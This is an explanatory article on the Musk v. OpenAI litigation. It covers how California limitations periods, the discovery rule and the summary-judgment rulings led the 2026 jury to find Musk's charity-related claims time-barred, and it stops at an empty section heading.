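# How the statute of limitations decided Musk v. OpenAI

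## The lawsuit and the legal terms needed to follow it

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of turning a charity that Musk had helped fund into a business. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

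The jurors heard three weeks of testimony about promises, motives and money. They then deliberated for less than two hours, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and decided the case on whether Musk had sued in time.

### The parties and the quarrel

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities. They agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that OpenAI would try to publish it as open source, and that nobody would run the organization for private gain. Musk and Altman became co-chairs. Most of this history is undisputed. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California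 set it out in January 2026 in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which sent the case to trial.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. By 2017 the founders had come to think that AGI would need more money than donations could provide. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and wanted control, which the others would not give him. In September 2017 he told them he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman assured him they wanted to keep it. He resigned from the board on February 20, 2018, but kept paying the rent.

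In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, with a cap on what investors could earn. It moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized the for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* gives the stakes after the reorganization as 27% for Microsoft and 47% for other investors and employees, which leaves about 26% for the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation.

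Musk summed this up on the witness stand by saying "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman and OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have sole control, according to the Associated Press report *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026). They also pointed to xAI, the rival AI company that Musk launched in 2023. In February 2025 he made an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI turned it down. The two accounts are not strictly opposed, since a donor who wants to hurt a competitor may still have a good claim. Whatever the donor's motives, the suit may also come too late.

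### Limitations periods and the merits

A statute of limitations is a law that sets how long a person has to sue. A claim filed after that deadline is time-barred, and the court dismisses it however strong it is.

Legislatures set such limits partly because witnesses forget or die and files go missing. In Oakland in 2026, lawyers asked people about conversations from 2017. Lost evidence is less of a concern here than in many old disputes because many emails from that year survive, but an email rarely settles what its writer meant or what its reader understood.

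A time limit also gives defendants repose, which is a date after which they can hire, borrow and plan without the risk of being sued over an old dispute. OpenAI relied on its 2019 structure to raise billions of dollars. A court order undoing that structure years later would also have affected investors and employees who took no part in the founders' talks.

A deadline also limits strategic delay. Without one, a donor who suspects misuse of a gift could wait to see how the venture turns out and sue only if it becomes valuable. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the verdict, so the gain from waiting could have been very large. Whether Musk did wait in this way depends on what he knew and when.

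A statute of limitations bars good claims along with bad ones, and it can reward a wrongdoer who hides the wrong for long enough. California's discovery rule reduces this second problem by delaying the start of the limitations period until the plaintiff discovers the claim or has reason to. Musk relied on that rule and said he discovered his claims in 2023.

The "merits" of a case concern whether the defendant did the alleged wrong, as distinct from whether the right person sued in time. For example, after a meeting with Musk in November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". The note is relevant to the merits because it may show what Brockman thought he owed Musk. It is much less useful on timing because Musk obtained it only through the lawsuit, and the documents that matter for timing are those that reached him years earlier.

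OpenAI also contested Musk's standing, meaning his legal right to bring the suit. California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state, refused in April 2025 to grant Musk relator status, which would have let him sue in the attorney general's name. OpenAI notified the court of the refusal in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). It also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money because he had routed his gifts through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds (charitable accounts in which a sponsor such as Fidelity legally owns the money and the donor only advises on its use). Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument, holding that a donor who attaches a purpose to a gift may sue to enforce that purpose, even if the gift passed through intermediaries.

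### The three claims that went to trial

Two of the claims were against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and one was against Microsoft.

**Breach of charitable trust** means using money given for a specific charitable purpose in a way that goes against that purpose. For example, a donor gives a hospital money for cancer research and the hospital builds a parking garage with it. The plaintiff has to show that the donor intended to create a trust, that the trust held property, and that it had a charitable purpose. A gift for an institution's general purposes creates no trust, and the two sides disagreed about whether Musk's donations were gifts of this kind. Musk maintained that he gave the money on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for the OpenAI defendants, told the jury in closing that the money came with no conditions, so Musk "does not have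 a charitable trust to enforce". When the judge refused in early 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026).

**Unjust enrichment** is keeping a benefit at another's expense when fairness requires giving it back. For example, a bank pays one customer's salary into a stranger's account by mistake, and the stranger keeps it. The customer and the stranger have no contract, but a court will treat the stranger as if he had agreed to return the money. Musk claimed that he and OpenAI had an unwritten understanding about what his donations were for, and that OpenAI broke it but kept the benefit.

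**Aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty**, the claim against Microsoft, means knowingly giving substantial help to someone who is breaching a duty of loyalty. An accountant does this if he draws up transfers for a trustee he knows is emptying a family trust. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant actually knew of the specific wrong, not just that he suspected something. Musk's evidence included an early 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. The claim against Microsoft could not succeed unless Musk first proved his case against OpenAI, because without a breach there was nothing for Microsoft to aid.

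### How the case shrank to three claims

Musk began with many more claims. His federal complaint of August 5, 2024 had 15 (Musk, 2024). The *First Amended Complaint* (2024), which he filed that November, had 26, including antitrust and racketeering claims, and added Microsoft as a defendant. After the judge dismissed several claims in May 2025, Musk made 21 in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025).

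On April 4, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers divided the lawsuit into two phases. Phase one covered the claims about the charity and Musk's donations. Phase two covered nine claims about competition, such as antitrust violations and false advertising, and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that two of 26 claims were left for trial. That count is right for the OpenAI defendants, but it can mislead because only some of the other 24 claims had failed or been dropped by Musk, and the rest were waiting for phase two.

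In phase one, the judge required Musk to choose between two overlapping theories. He could claim that he and OpenAI had a real contract, unwritten but implied by their conduct, or he could claim unjust enrichment, which needs no real contract. He chose unjust enrichment on October 9, 2025. In January 2026 the judge removed his claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract, since he was no longer asserting that one existed. She also removed a separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft, to which Musk had given nothing directly. She denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is allowed only when no important fact is in genuine dispute.

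That left two fraud claims alongside the three that reached the jury. In the main one, Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman assured him in late 2017 and early 2018 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while they secretly planned otherwise. Days before trial he agreed to drop both claims, and the judge allowed it on April 24, 2026, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). The stated aim was to "streamline" the case. Dropping the claims meant the jury would not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had lied to Musk, which many observers saw as the central question in the dispute. It also reduced his chances of winning punitive damages, which he had said he would seek if he won on the claims of intentional wrongdoing.

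Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted the judge's proposal to split the trial into a liability stage, on whether the defendants did wrong, and a remedies stage, on what they would owe (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). The jury would sit only for the liability stage, and its verdict would be advisory, so the judge could depart from it. News reports often call these stages "phases", but both belonged to phase one of the lawsuit.

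### What Musk asked for

Most of the money Musk sought was disgorgement, which requires a defendant to hand over what it gained, regardless of what the plaintiff lost, so a gift of $38 million could support a demand about 3,500 times as large. C. Paul Wazzan, an economist Musk hired as an expert, attributed 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026). In a January 2026 court notice, Musk used Wazzan's estimates to claim $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft.

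The two upper figures add up to $134.49 billion, which news reports gave as "$134 billion." Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* still used that figure at closing arguments. By then other outlets, including The Star in *Elon Musk's court battle against OpenAI enters homestretch* (2026), had switched to about $150 billion. After the verdict, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported up to $180 billion, citing CNBC.

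The totals most likely differ because OpenAI's valuation kept rising. Wazzan had used a valuation of about $500 billion, and by May it was $852 billion. But the later totals don't match a proportional increase, which would raise $134 billion to about $229 billion. The $134 billion figure is the safest to use because its parts are in a court filing. It is the top of a range that began at $78.8 billion, and the judge alone would have decided how much of it, if any, to award.

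In January Musk was claiming the money for himself, but in April he asked that it go to OpenAI's nonprofit, after the judge had raised a concern that he would use the trial to enrich himself. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reported that he promised to seek no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controls. OpenAI complained of a "legal ambush" so close to trial.

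Besides money, Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also wanted the two men to turn over their shares and other financial gains to the nonprofit, according to The Decoder's *Musk updates OpenAI lawsuit to redirect potential $150B in damages*. Brockman's stake alone was worth about $30 billion. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was holding a hearing on remedies on the morning of May 18 when the jury sent word that it had a verdict. Because the claims were dismissed, she had no remedy to decide.

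### Timetable of the litigation

Musk sued twice, first in a California state court and then in federal court. He filed the federal suit on August 5, 2024, and the court counted back from that date to decide whether he had sued too late.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 29, 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in San Francisco Superior Court; he withdraws the suit in June |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk files the federal lawsuit |
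| November 14, 2024 | Musk expands it to 26 claims and adds Microsoft |
| March 2025 | The judge refuses to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial |
| April 4, 2025 | The judge divides the lawsuit into two phases |
| April 9, 2025 | OpenAI files counterclaims |
| May 22, 2025 | Musk files the second amended complaint, with 21 claims |
| October 9, 2025 | Musk chooses unjust enrichment over implied contract |
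| January 15, 2026 | The judge denies OpenAI summary judgment and narrows the case against Microsoft |
| April 24, 2026 | The judge lets Musk drop the fraud claims |
| April 27, 2026 | The judge seats nine jurors |
| May 18, 2026 | The jury finds the claims late; the judge adopts the finding and dismisses them |

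## Working out the deadline for each claim

To decide whether a claim is late, a court counts back from the day the plaintiff filed it by the length of the limitations period to find the cutoff date. If the limitations period started to run before that date, the claim is time-barred. Musk's three remaining claims arose under California law, and federal courts apply the state's limitations periods to such claims.

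The three claims had three different cutoff dates. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* gives them from the 17 pages of legal instructions that Judge Gonzalez Rogers handed to the jury:

| Claim | Defendants | Filing date | Limitations period | Cutoff date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
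| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

One passage of the article misprints Microsoft's cutoff as 2022. The correct cutoff is November 2021, three years before November 2024, and that date appears elsewhere in the article.

A later cutoff date is worse for the plaintiff because any claim whose time limit started running before the cutoff is too late. If the time limits on all three of Musk's claims had started running in January 2022, only his unjust enrichment claim would have been late. The differences between the cutoffs mattered less in practice, because Musk said he discovered his claims in 2023, after all three dates, while OpenAI pointed mainly to 2017 and 2019, before all three.

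### Where the periods come from

The two-year deadline for unjust enrichment comes from section 339 of the California Code of Civil Procedure, which covers obligations that do not rest on a written document. The US District Court for the Northern District of California applied that section in January 2026 because Musk's claim rested on quasi-contract, meaning an agreement that a court imposes on people who never made one. Musk might have had a third year if he had based the claim on fraud, for which section 338(d) allows three years. But OpenAI had argued that the claim should fail because it merely repeated his fraud claims. Musk saved the claim by presenting it as separate, and at the hearing he conceded that it rested on quasi-contract, which left him with the shorter period.

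The three-year period for the trust claim is harder to trace to a statute, and Local News Matters reports it without citing one. The judge did not need to settle the point in January, because OpenAI (2025) had argued in its motion for summary judgment that the fraud and unjust enrichment claims were late, but had not argued that the trust claim was.

The three-year deadline could come from either of two provisions. Section 16460 of the California Probate Code gives a trust's beneficiary three years to sue the trustee, usually counted from when the beneficiary discovered the problem or should have. This provision fits Musk's claim imperfectly because he was a donor, not a beneficiary. The other is section 338(d), which California courts also apply to breaches of fiduciary duty that rest on fraud. For other breaches of fiduciary duty, they generally allow four years under the catch-all section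 343.

Musk had dropped his fraud claims before trial, so he could at least argue for a four-year limitations period on the trust claim. That would have moved the cutoff back to August 5, 2020, but OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, before even that date.

The claim against Microsoft probably has a three-year deadline because the trust claim does. California courts generally give a plaintiff as long to sue someone who helped with a wrong as to sue the person who committed it.

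### Why the filing dates were August and November 2024

Microsoft's cutoff date is later because Musk sued Microsoft later. He filed his original complaint on August 5, 2024, and added Microsoft in an amended complaint on November 14, 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, order of March 4, 2025). When a plaintiff adds a defendant to an existing lawsuit, the limitations clock for that defendant normally stops only on the day the plaintiff adds it.

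California lets a plaintiff who does not know who wronged him avoid this by suing an unnamed "Doe" defendant and filling in the name later, which keeps the earlier filing date. Musk could hardly have done this with Microsoft, since it had publicly announced its first investment in OpenAI in July 2019.

Musk's state suit of February 2024, which Fortune (2025) described as one for breach of contract, did not help him either, because he had withdrawn it. Courts generally treat a withdrawn suit as if it had never been filed, so the limitations period keeps running. California makes an exception for a plaintiff who wins at trial but has the judgment reversed on appeal for a reason unrelated to the merits, but Musk's state suit never got that far. A court can also pause the clock out of fairness, typically when a plaintiff has pursued another remedy in good faith and the delay has not harmed the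 defendant. The dates in the jury instructions are calculated from the two federal filings, with no such pause.

If Musk had kept the state suit going and it had included the same claims, the cutoff dates for OpenAI would have been about five months earlier, at the end of February 2021 and February 2022. Microsoft's date would have stayed the same because Microsoft was not a defendant in that suit.

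### Two common mistakes about the deadline

Many news reports described the deadline as a single three-year limit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, for example, said Musk had "missed the three-year window to file a claim". Three years is correct for two of the claims, but the January ruling and the jury instructions used a two-year period for unjust enrichment. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) gave a separate date for Microsoft but listed August 2021 for both claims against OpenAI, which does not match that two-year period. The judge never planned on one limit, and told the parties in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) that the jury would decide whether Musk had sued "within each claim's limitation period".

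The second mistake is more serious. CBS News also described OpenAI's position as being that Musk could not claim any harm from before August 2021, which makes the cutoff sound like only a limit on damages. But if the limitations period for a claim started to run before that claim's cutoff date, the whole claim is late, including any part about later harm.

In *Vaca v. Wachovia Mortgage* (2011), the California Court of Appeal held that the time to sue runs from the first injury the plaintiff could have sued over, "even if the injury will linger or compound". Suppose a builder puts a bad roof on a house in 2015 and the owner notices that winter. The owner cannot sue in 2024 over water that came in during 2023, because the later leaks are further damage from the old wrong, and his time to sue over that wrong has run out.

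OpenAI had much to gain from the timing defense because it could bar Musk's claims entirely. Most of the money at issue came after 2021, including Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. If the cutoff had limited only damages, Musk could have lost the argument about 2019 and still sought most of OpenAI's value.

### When a claim starts to run

The cutoff dates are simple arithmetic. It is harder to say when each claim started to run.

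The basic rule is that a claim accrues on "the occurrence of the last element essential to the cause of action". Judge Gonzalez Rogers took this definition from *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions*, a 2013 decision of the California Supreme Court. An element is something a plaintiff has to prove. The elements of breach of a charitable trust include the existence of the trust and a breach of it, so a donor who distrusts a charity has no claim while it is still using his money properly.

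This gave Musk an argument that did not depend on what he knew. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he argued that the breach was not complete until the 2023 Microsoft investment, which removed the caps on investors' profits. If that is right, the trust claim did not exist before 2023, and filing it in 2024 could not have been too late.

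OpenAI argued that the period for unjust enrichment started much earlier, because a claim to get money back accrues no later than the plaintiff's last payment, which Musk made in September 2020. That rule makes sense when the defendant tricked the plaintiff into paying, because the wrong is complete once the plaintiff pays. It fits a conditional gift less well. If a hospital honors a donor's condition for five years and then breaks it, a two-year period counted from the gift would end before the donor had anything to sue about. The judge did not rule on this argument and left the timing of the claim for trial.

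The discovery rule, for which the judge also cited *Aryeh*, can delay accrual until the plaintiff has "reason to discover" the claim, but it cannot make a claim accrue earlier. Even if Musk suspected in 2017 that OpenAI would abandon its mission, that suspicion could not start the limitations period for a breach that had not yet happened.

"Reason to discover" is the strict part of the rule. A plaintiff who has reason to discover a claim is on what lawyers call inquiry notice. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 455. Statute of Limitations* (2025), the state's model jury instruction on the discovery rule, collects the main court decisions. Under *Norgart v. Upjohn* (1999), a plaintiff discovers a claim when he suspects that someone has done something wrong to him, in the everyday sense of "wrong", even if he has no proof and does not know that the law gives him a claim.

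The limitations period starts when the plaintiff first suspects wrongdoing or when he knows facts that would make a reasonable person suspect it, whichever comes first. A claim can therefore expire even if the plaintiff was too trusting to suspect anything, and his own suspicion starts the period even if a reasonable person would not have shared it.

From then on the plaintiff has to investigate. As the California courts put it, "she cannot wait for the facts to find her". If she does nothing, a court will treat her as knowing whatever a reasonable investigation would have turned up.

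Two other decisions in the collection help plaintiffs. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), a patient suspected that her surgeon had been negligent and sued in time. She learned only later that a surgical stapler might have caused the injury. The California Supreme Court held that her suspicion of the surgeon did not necessarily start the clock on her claim against the stapler's manufacturer, if a reasonable investigation would not have revealed the manufacturer's role. In *Nelson v. Indevus Pharmaceuticals* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a patient had no duty to follow the news for reports that her medicine was dangerous. A court counts press coverage against a plaintiff who saw it, but does not assume that he did.

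*Nelson* probably did little for Musk. OpenAI relied heavily on documents that Altman had sent him directly, and on Musk's own public comments.

### What the jury had to decide, and who had to prove it

California's model instructions split the timing question into two steps, and a different side has the burden of proof in each. In a civil case, the side with the burden has to show that its version is more likely true than not.

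As a first step, Instruction 454 requires the defendant to prove that the plaintiff's "claimed harm" occurred before the cutoff date. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 338. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the version for contract cases, puts the same burden on the defendant. The phrase "claimed harm" is slightly misleading because it means every element of the claim, not just the plaintiff's loss.

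Instruction 455 adds the discovery rule. If the defendant succeeds at the first step, the plaintiff can still win on timing, but now he has to prove his own ignorance. The model offers two ways to do it, and the judge picks the one that suits the facts:

- The plaintiff did not discover the wrong before the cutoff date and did not know facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect it.
- The plaintiff did not discover the factual basis of the claim before the cutoff date, and a reasonable and diligent investigation would not have revealed it. This is the option for cases like *Fox*.

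Judge Gonzalez Rogers seems to have combined the two. Subburam (2026), in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, quotes a test that required Musk to show that, up to the cutoff date for the trust claim, he was unaware of the claimed harm and of any facts that should have made a reasonable person suspicious. He also had to show that he "could not have discovered those facts with reasonable diligence".

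If that quotation is complete, the test was harder for Musk than either model option alone. Under the first option, a plaintiff who knew nothing suspicious is in time, regardless of what he might have found by looking. Under the second, a plaintiff with suspicions is still in time if looking would have been useless. The combined wording required Musk to have had no suspicious facts and no reasonable way of finding them. *Fox* provides some support for this, since the court held that plaintiffs are presumed to know what they had the opportunity to learn from sources open to them. But that passage concerns people who already have a reason to investigate, and a lawyer for Musk could argue that the judge's wording left out that condition.

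The split burden also meant that OpenAI had to prove at trial that any breach was complete before August 2021, while insisting that there had never been one. Local News Matters called this "an interesting dance", though it is an ordinary way to defend a lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that if the for-profit subsidiary betrayed the charity, it did so in 2019, when Musk knew about it.

Musk's argument that the breach happened only in 2023 challenged the first step, where OpenAI had the burden of proof. His argument that he learned of the breach only in 2023 belonged to the second step, where he had to persuade the jury. The first argument was therefore safer for him, provided the jury accepted that the 2019 restructuring and the early Microsoft deals were not already a breach.

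### Continuous accrual and fraudulent concealment

Two further doctrines can save a claim that looks late, and both seem at first to suit Musk's story.

Continuous accrual applies when a defendant repeatedly breaches a recurring obligation. Each breach starts its own clock. *Aryeh*, which the judge cited for the discovery rule, is best known for this doctrine. The owner of a copy shop leased machines from Canon and paid for each copy. He noticed early on that Canon was also charging him for test copies its technicians made during repairs, but he didn't sue until years later. The California Supreme Court held that each improper charge was a separate wrong, so he could still sue over the recent charges but not the old ones. Under this doctrine, the cutoff date does work the way CBS News described it, as a limit on damages.

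A trustee's duty to respect the purpose of a gift continues for as long as he holds the property, so Musk could have argued that the Microsoft deals of 2019, 2021 and 2023 were three separate breaches. He might then have missed the deadline for the first two but still been able to sue over the 2023 deal, which was by far the largest.

OpenAI would have had a good reply, because its subsidiary took over nearly all of the nonprofit's intellectual property and staff after the 2019 restructuring. If that was the breach, the later investments look more like consequences of it than new breaches with their own deadlines. The answer would depend on how much the 2023 deal changed. An investment on the old terms would be a consequence of the 2019 structure, but removing the profit caps could be a new breach.

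Fraudulent concealment stops the clock while a defendant hides the wrong by deception, whereas the discovery rule can protect a plaintiff even if nobody deceived him. The plaintiff has the burden of proof under both. Fraudulent concealment protects him only until he discovers the wrong or reasonably should have, so it does little for someone who already has good reason to be suspicious. It matters most when a plaintiff asks questions and gets a false but believable answer, because a reasonable person might then stop asking.

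Musk's arguments resembled those for continuous accrual and fraudulent concealment. In opposing summary judgment, he argued that OpenAI had become a for-profit company gradually and in secret. He called its public disclosures "bare bones" and said they hid that the profit cap was "illusory". But he used these points to explain why he had not discovered his claims until 2023, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered them under the discovery rule. In its ruling, the court did not mention continuous accrual, or fraudulent concealment as a separate reason to extend the deadline.

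It is unclear whether the jury was instructed on either doctrine. Neither Local News Matters nor Subburam mentions such an instruction, but both give only parts of the 17 pages. Local News Matters describes the question as whether Musk knew, or should have known, of each claim at any time before its cutoff date. A jury following that wording would have had no obvious way to find the 2019 claim late and a separate 2023 claim on time.

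### An invented example

Ana gives money to a charitable music school on the condition that children's lessons stay free. In June of year one the school signs a contract that hands its building and teachers to a company, and the company starts charging children for lessons. That autumn a neighbor tells Ana he has heard that the school is "going commercial". In June of year two the school announces a partnership with the company and mentions that some children will pay fees. Ana reads the announcement and does nothing. In June of year five a former teacher shows her the full contract. She sues that December.

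With a three-year limitations period, the cutoff date is in December of year two. The school has to prove that the breach came before then, which is easy because the company was already charging children in year one. Ana then has to prove that she had no reason to suspect anything before the cutoff date.

The rumor alone might not have started the limitations period, since a reasonable person could have dismissed a vague claim from a neighbor with no first-hand knowledge. But if Ana emailed her sister that night to say the school had cheated her, she actually suspected a wrong, and her time to sue ran out in year four.

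The announcement is a bigger problem because it contradicted the condition of her gift, and a reasonable person would have started asking questions. Her three years began in June of year two at the latest and ended in June of year five, so she sued six months late. The deadline is the same even though she learned the full extent of the deal only from the contract.

If the announcement had instead promised that children's lessons would stay free and that the company would pay for new pianos, Ana would have had much less reason to suspect a breach. With no other warning, her three years would have started when she saw the contract, and she could have sued until June of year eight. Much of the dispute between Musk and OpenAI was about which announcement was closer to what Musk learned in 2019.

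If Ana had called the school after reading the original announcement and the director had lied that only adults would pay, she could plead fraudulent concealment, but she would have to show that it was reasonable to believe him. If a court treated each term's fees as a separate breach, continuous accrual would let her sue over the fees for terms after December of year two, but a claim over the original handover of the building and teachers would still be too late.

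## Deciding whether the question needs a trial

A judge can throw out a late claim before trial, which would have spared OpenAI months of gathering evidence and three weeks in court. OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to do this twice, but she refused in May 2025, on its motion to dismiss, and again in January 2026, on its motion for summary judgment. A defendant usually cannot appeal such a refusal until the case is over, so the timing question went to trial with everything else.

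### The motion to dismiss

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would make a valid claim. She hears no witnesses and generally considers only the complaint and the papers attached to it. A defendant can win on timing at this stage only if the plaintiff's own account shows that he sued too late, as when a complaint filed in 2024 describes a car crash in 2015.

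OpenAI argued that Musk's fraud claim was late on this test because Altman had emailed him in 2019 about the first for-profit entity. Gonzalez Rogers (2025) briefly rejected the argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that the email "did not relate to OpenAI, Inc.", the nonprofit at the center of the alleged promises, so she could not find the claim late "on this record".

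This is a fine distinction, since the new entity was the nonprofit's own subsidiary. But hearing that a charity has set up a business doesn't tell a donor that the charity has abandoned its purpose, so it gives the donor no reason to sue. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo later made a similar point to the jury, comparing OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos, the Daily Journal reports. Because the judge had to read the allegations in Musk's favor, this distinction was enough to keep the claim alive.

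### What summary judgment requires

By the time of OpenAI's second attempt, the two sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath, so the judge could consider that evidence. Under Rule 56(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the side that wants summary judgment must show "no genuine dispute as to any material fact". A fact is material if it could change the outcome, and a dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could decide it either way. The judge reads the evidence in the light most favorable to the other side and does not decide which witnesses to believe.

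OpenAI stressed the rule that when a plaintiff will have the burden of proof at trial, the defendant only has to point out that the plaintiff lacks evidence. The plaintiff must then produce "significant probative evidence." Musk would have the burden on the discovery rule, so OpenAI could argue that he had to produce such evidence of his ignorance.

The judge relied on a rule that favors holding a trial. In *SEC v. Seaboard* (1982), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that notice of fraud is a question for the finder of fact. A defendant who wants a judge to settle it without a trial therefore has "an extremely difficult burden".

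Courts take this view because inquiry notice depends on what a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position would have suspected. That depends on how much he read, what people had told him before, and whether he had good reason to trust them. Two people can agree on what an email says and still disagree about whether it should have worried the reader. In its January order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Musk and OpenAI accepted the basic facts but disagreed about their "import or framing".

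The burden is heavy, but defendants sometimes meet it. OpenAI cited *Vera v. REL-BC*, a 2021 case in which the California Court of Appeal upheld summary judgment against a plaintiff who had "reason to be suspicious and should have investigated". *Seaboard* also predates 1986, when the US Supreme Court made summary judgment easier for defendants to obtain. The rule OpenAI stressed comes from that later line of cases.

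### OpenAI's dates and Musk's answer

In its motion of October 17, 2025, OpenAI argued that Musk had discovered the alleged fraud in 2017, or in 2019 at the latest.

The 2017 date came from Musk's deposition, his sworn testimony before trial. He said he had "felt he was being tricked" that year and had begun to suspect that Altman and Brockman really wanted "a closed-source maximum-profit entity". If the three-year period for fraud started then, it ended in 2020.

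OpenAI relied on documents to argue that Musk knew enough by 2019 to protect his own interests, then waited years before alleging fraud. In August 2018, Altman sent Musk a term sheet outlining the deal for investors in the for-profit subsidiary, and in March 2019 he sent a draft of the public announcement. Musk responded to press coverage of the announcement by asking Altman to make it "explicit" that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Microsoft's $1 billion investment became public in July 2019. By OpenAI's account, Musk's time to sue ran out in 2022.

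OpenAI separately argued that the unjust enrichment claim was too late, counting from Musk's last donation on September 14, 2020. A two-year limit from that date expired in September 2022. Even if Musk had based the claim on fraud and gotten a third year, he would have had to sue by September 2023, 11 months before he did.

Musk answered that the change had been gradual and that OpenAI had disclosed little about it. When Altman told him about the new company in March 2019, Altman wrote that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit", though the cap on profits was "north of $250 billion". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all of the nonprofit's assets into the subsidiary. Musk said that he understood the extent of the change only in 2023, when OpenAI announced its $10 billion deal with Microsoft.

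### The January order on timing

On January 15, 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected the 2017 date, citing an earlier part of her order on whether Musk had relied on Altman's and Brockman's assurances. She had written there that his testimony "does not conclusively establish" that he knew in 2017 that he could not rely on them. The two men had reassured him repeatedly, and he kept giving money until September 2020.

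This is the weakest step in her reasoning. Suspicion alone is enough to start the limitations period, so whether Musk *knew* he could not trust the two men is the wrong test. He said he felt tricked, which suggests that he suspected something.

The order of events gives the ruling better support. On September 20, 2017, Musk wrote to the others that he might be "a fool" who was funding their startup for free. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk alleged in his fraud claim that this reply, among other statements, was a lie, and he could not have discovered that lie before Altman sent the reply. According to OpenAI, Musk had already stopped his large quarterly donations in August, so at least some of his suspicion seems to have come first, but a jury could have found that the reply reassured him.

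On the 2019 date, the judge described OpenAI's documents and Musk's explanations, then concluded in one sentence that these "competing narratives" left a genuine dispute about when Musk discovered the fraud or should have discovered it. She did not go through the documents one by one or explain how a reasonable person could have read the term sheet without becoming suspicious. The best explanation is probably the gap between what Altman disclosed and what he left out.

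She dealt with unjust enrichment even more quickly. She noted OpenAI's argument about the last donation, then wrote that under the discovery rule "the claim survives" if Musk had no reason to discover it until 2023. That follows, because the rule can postpone the start of the limitations period past the last donation. But because the period was two years, Musk had to have been justifiably unaware of the claim until August 2022, a year longer than for fraud. She did not discuss what he might have learned in that year.

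The judge found enough evidence for a trial but did not decide whether that evidence was true. The order did not settle the date, and it did not establish that Musk had discovered anything in 2023 or that anyone had lied to him. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff went further in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), saying the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given false assurances.

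### How far the reasoning applied to the trust claim

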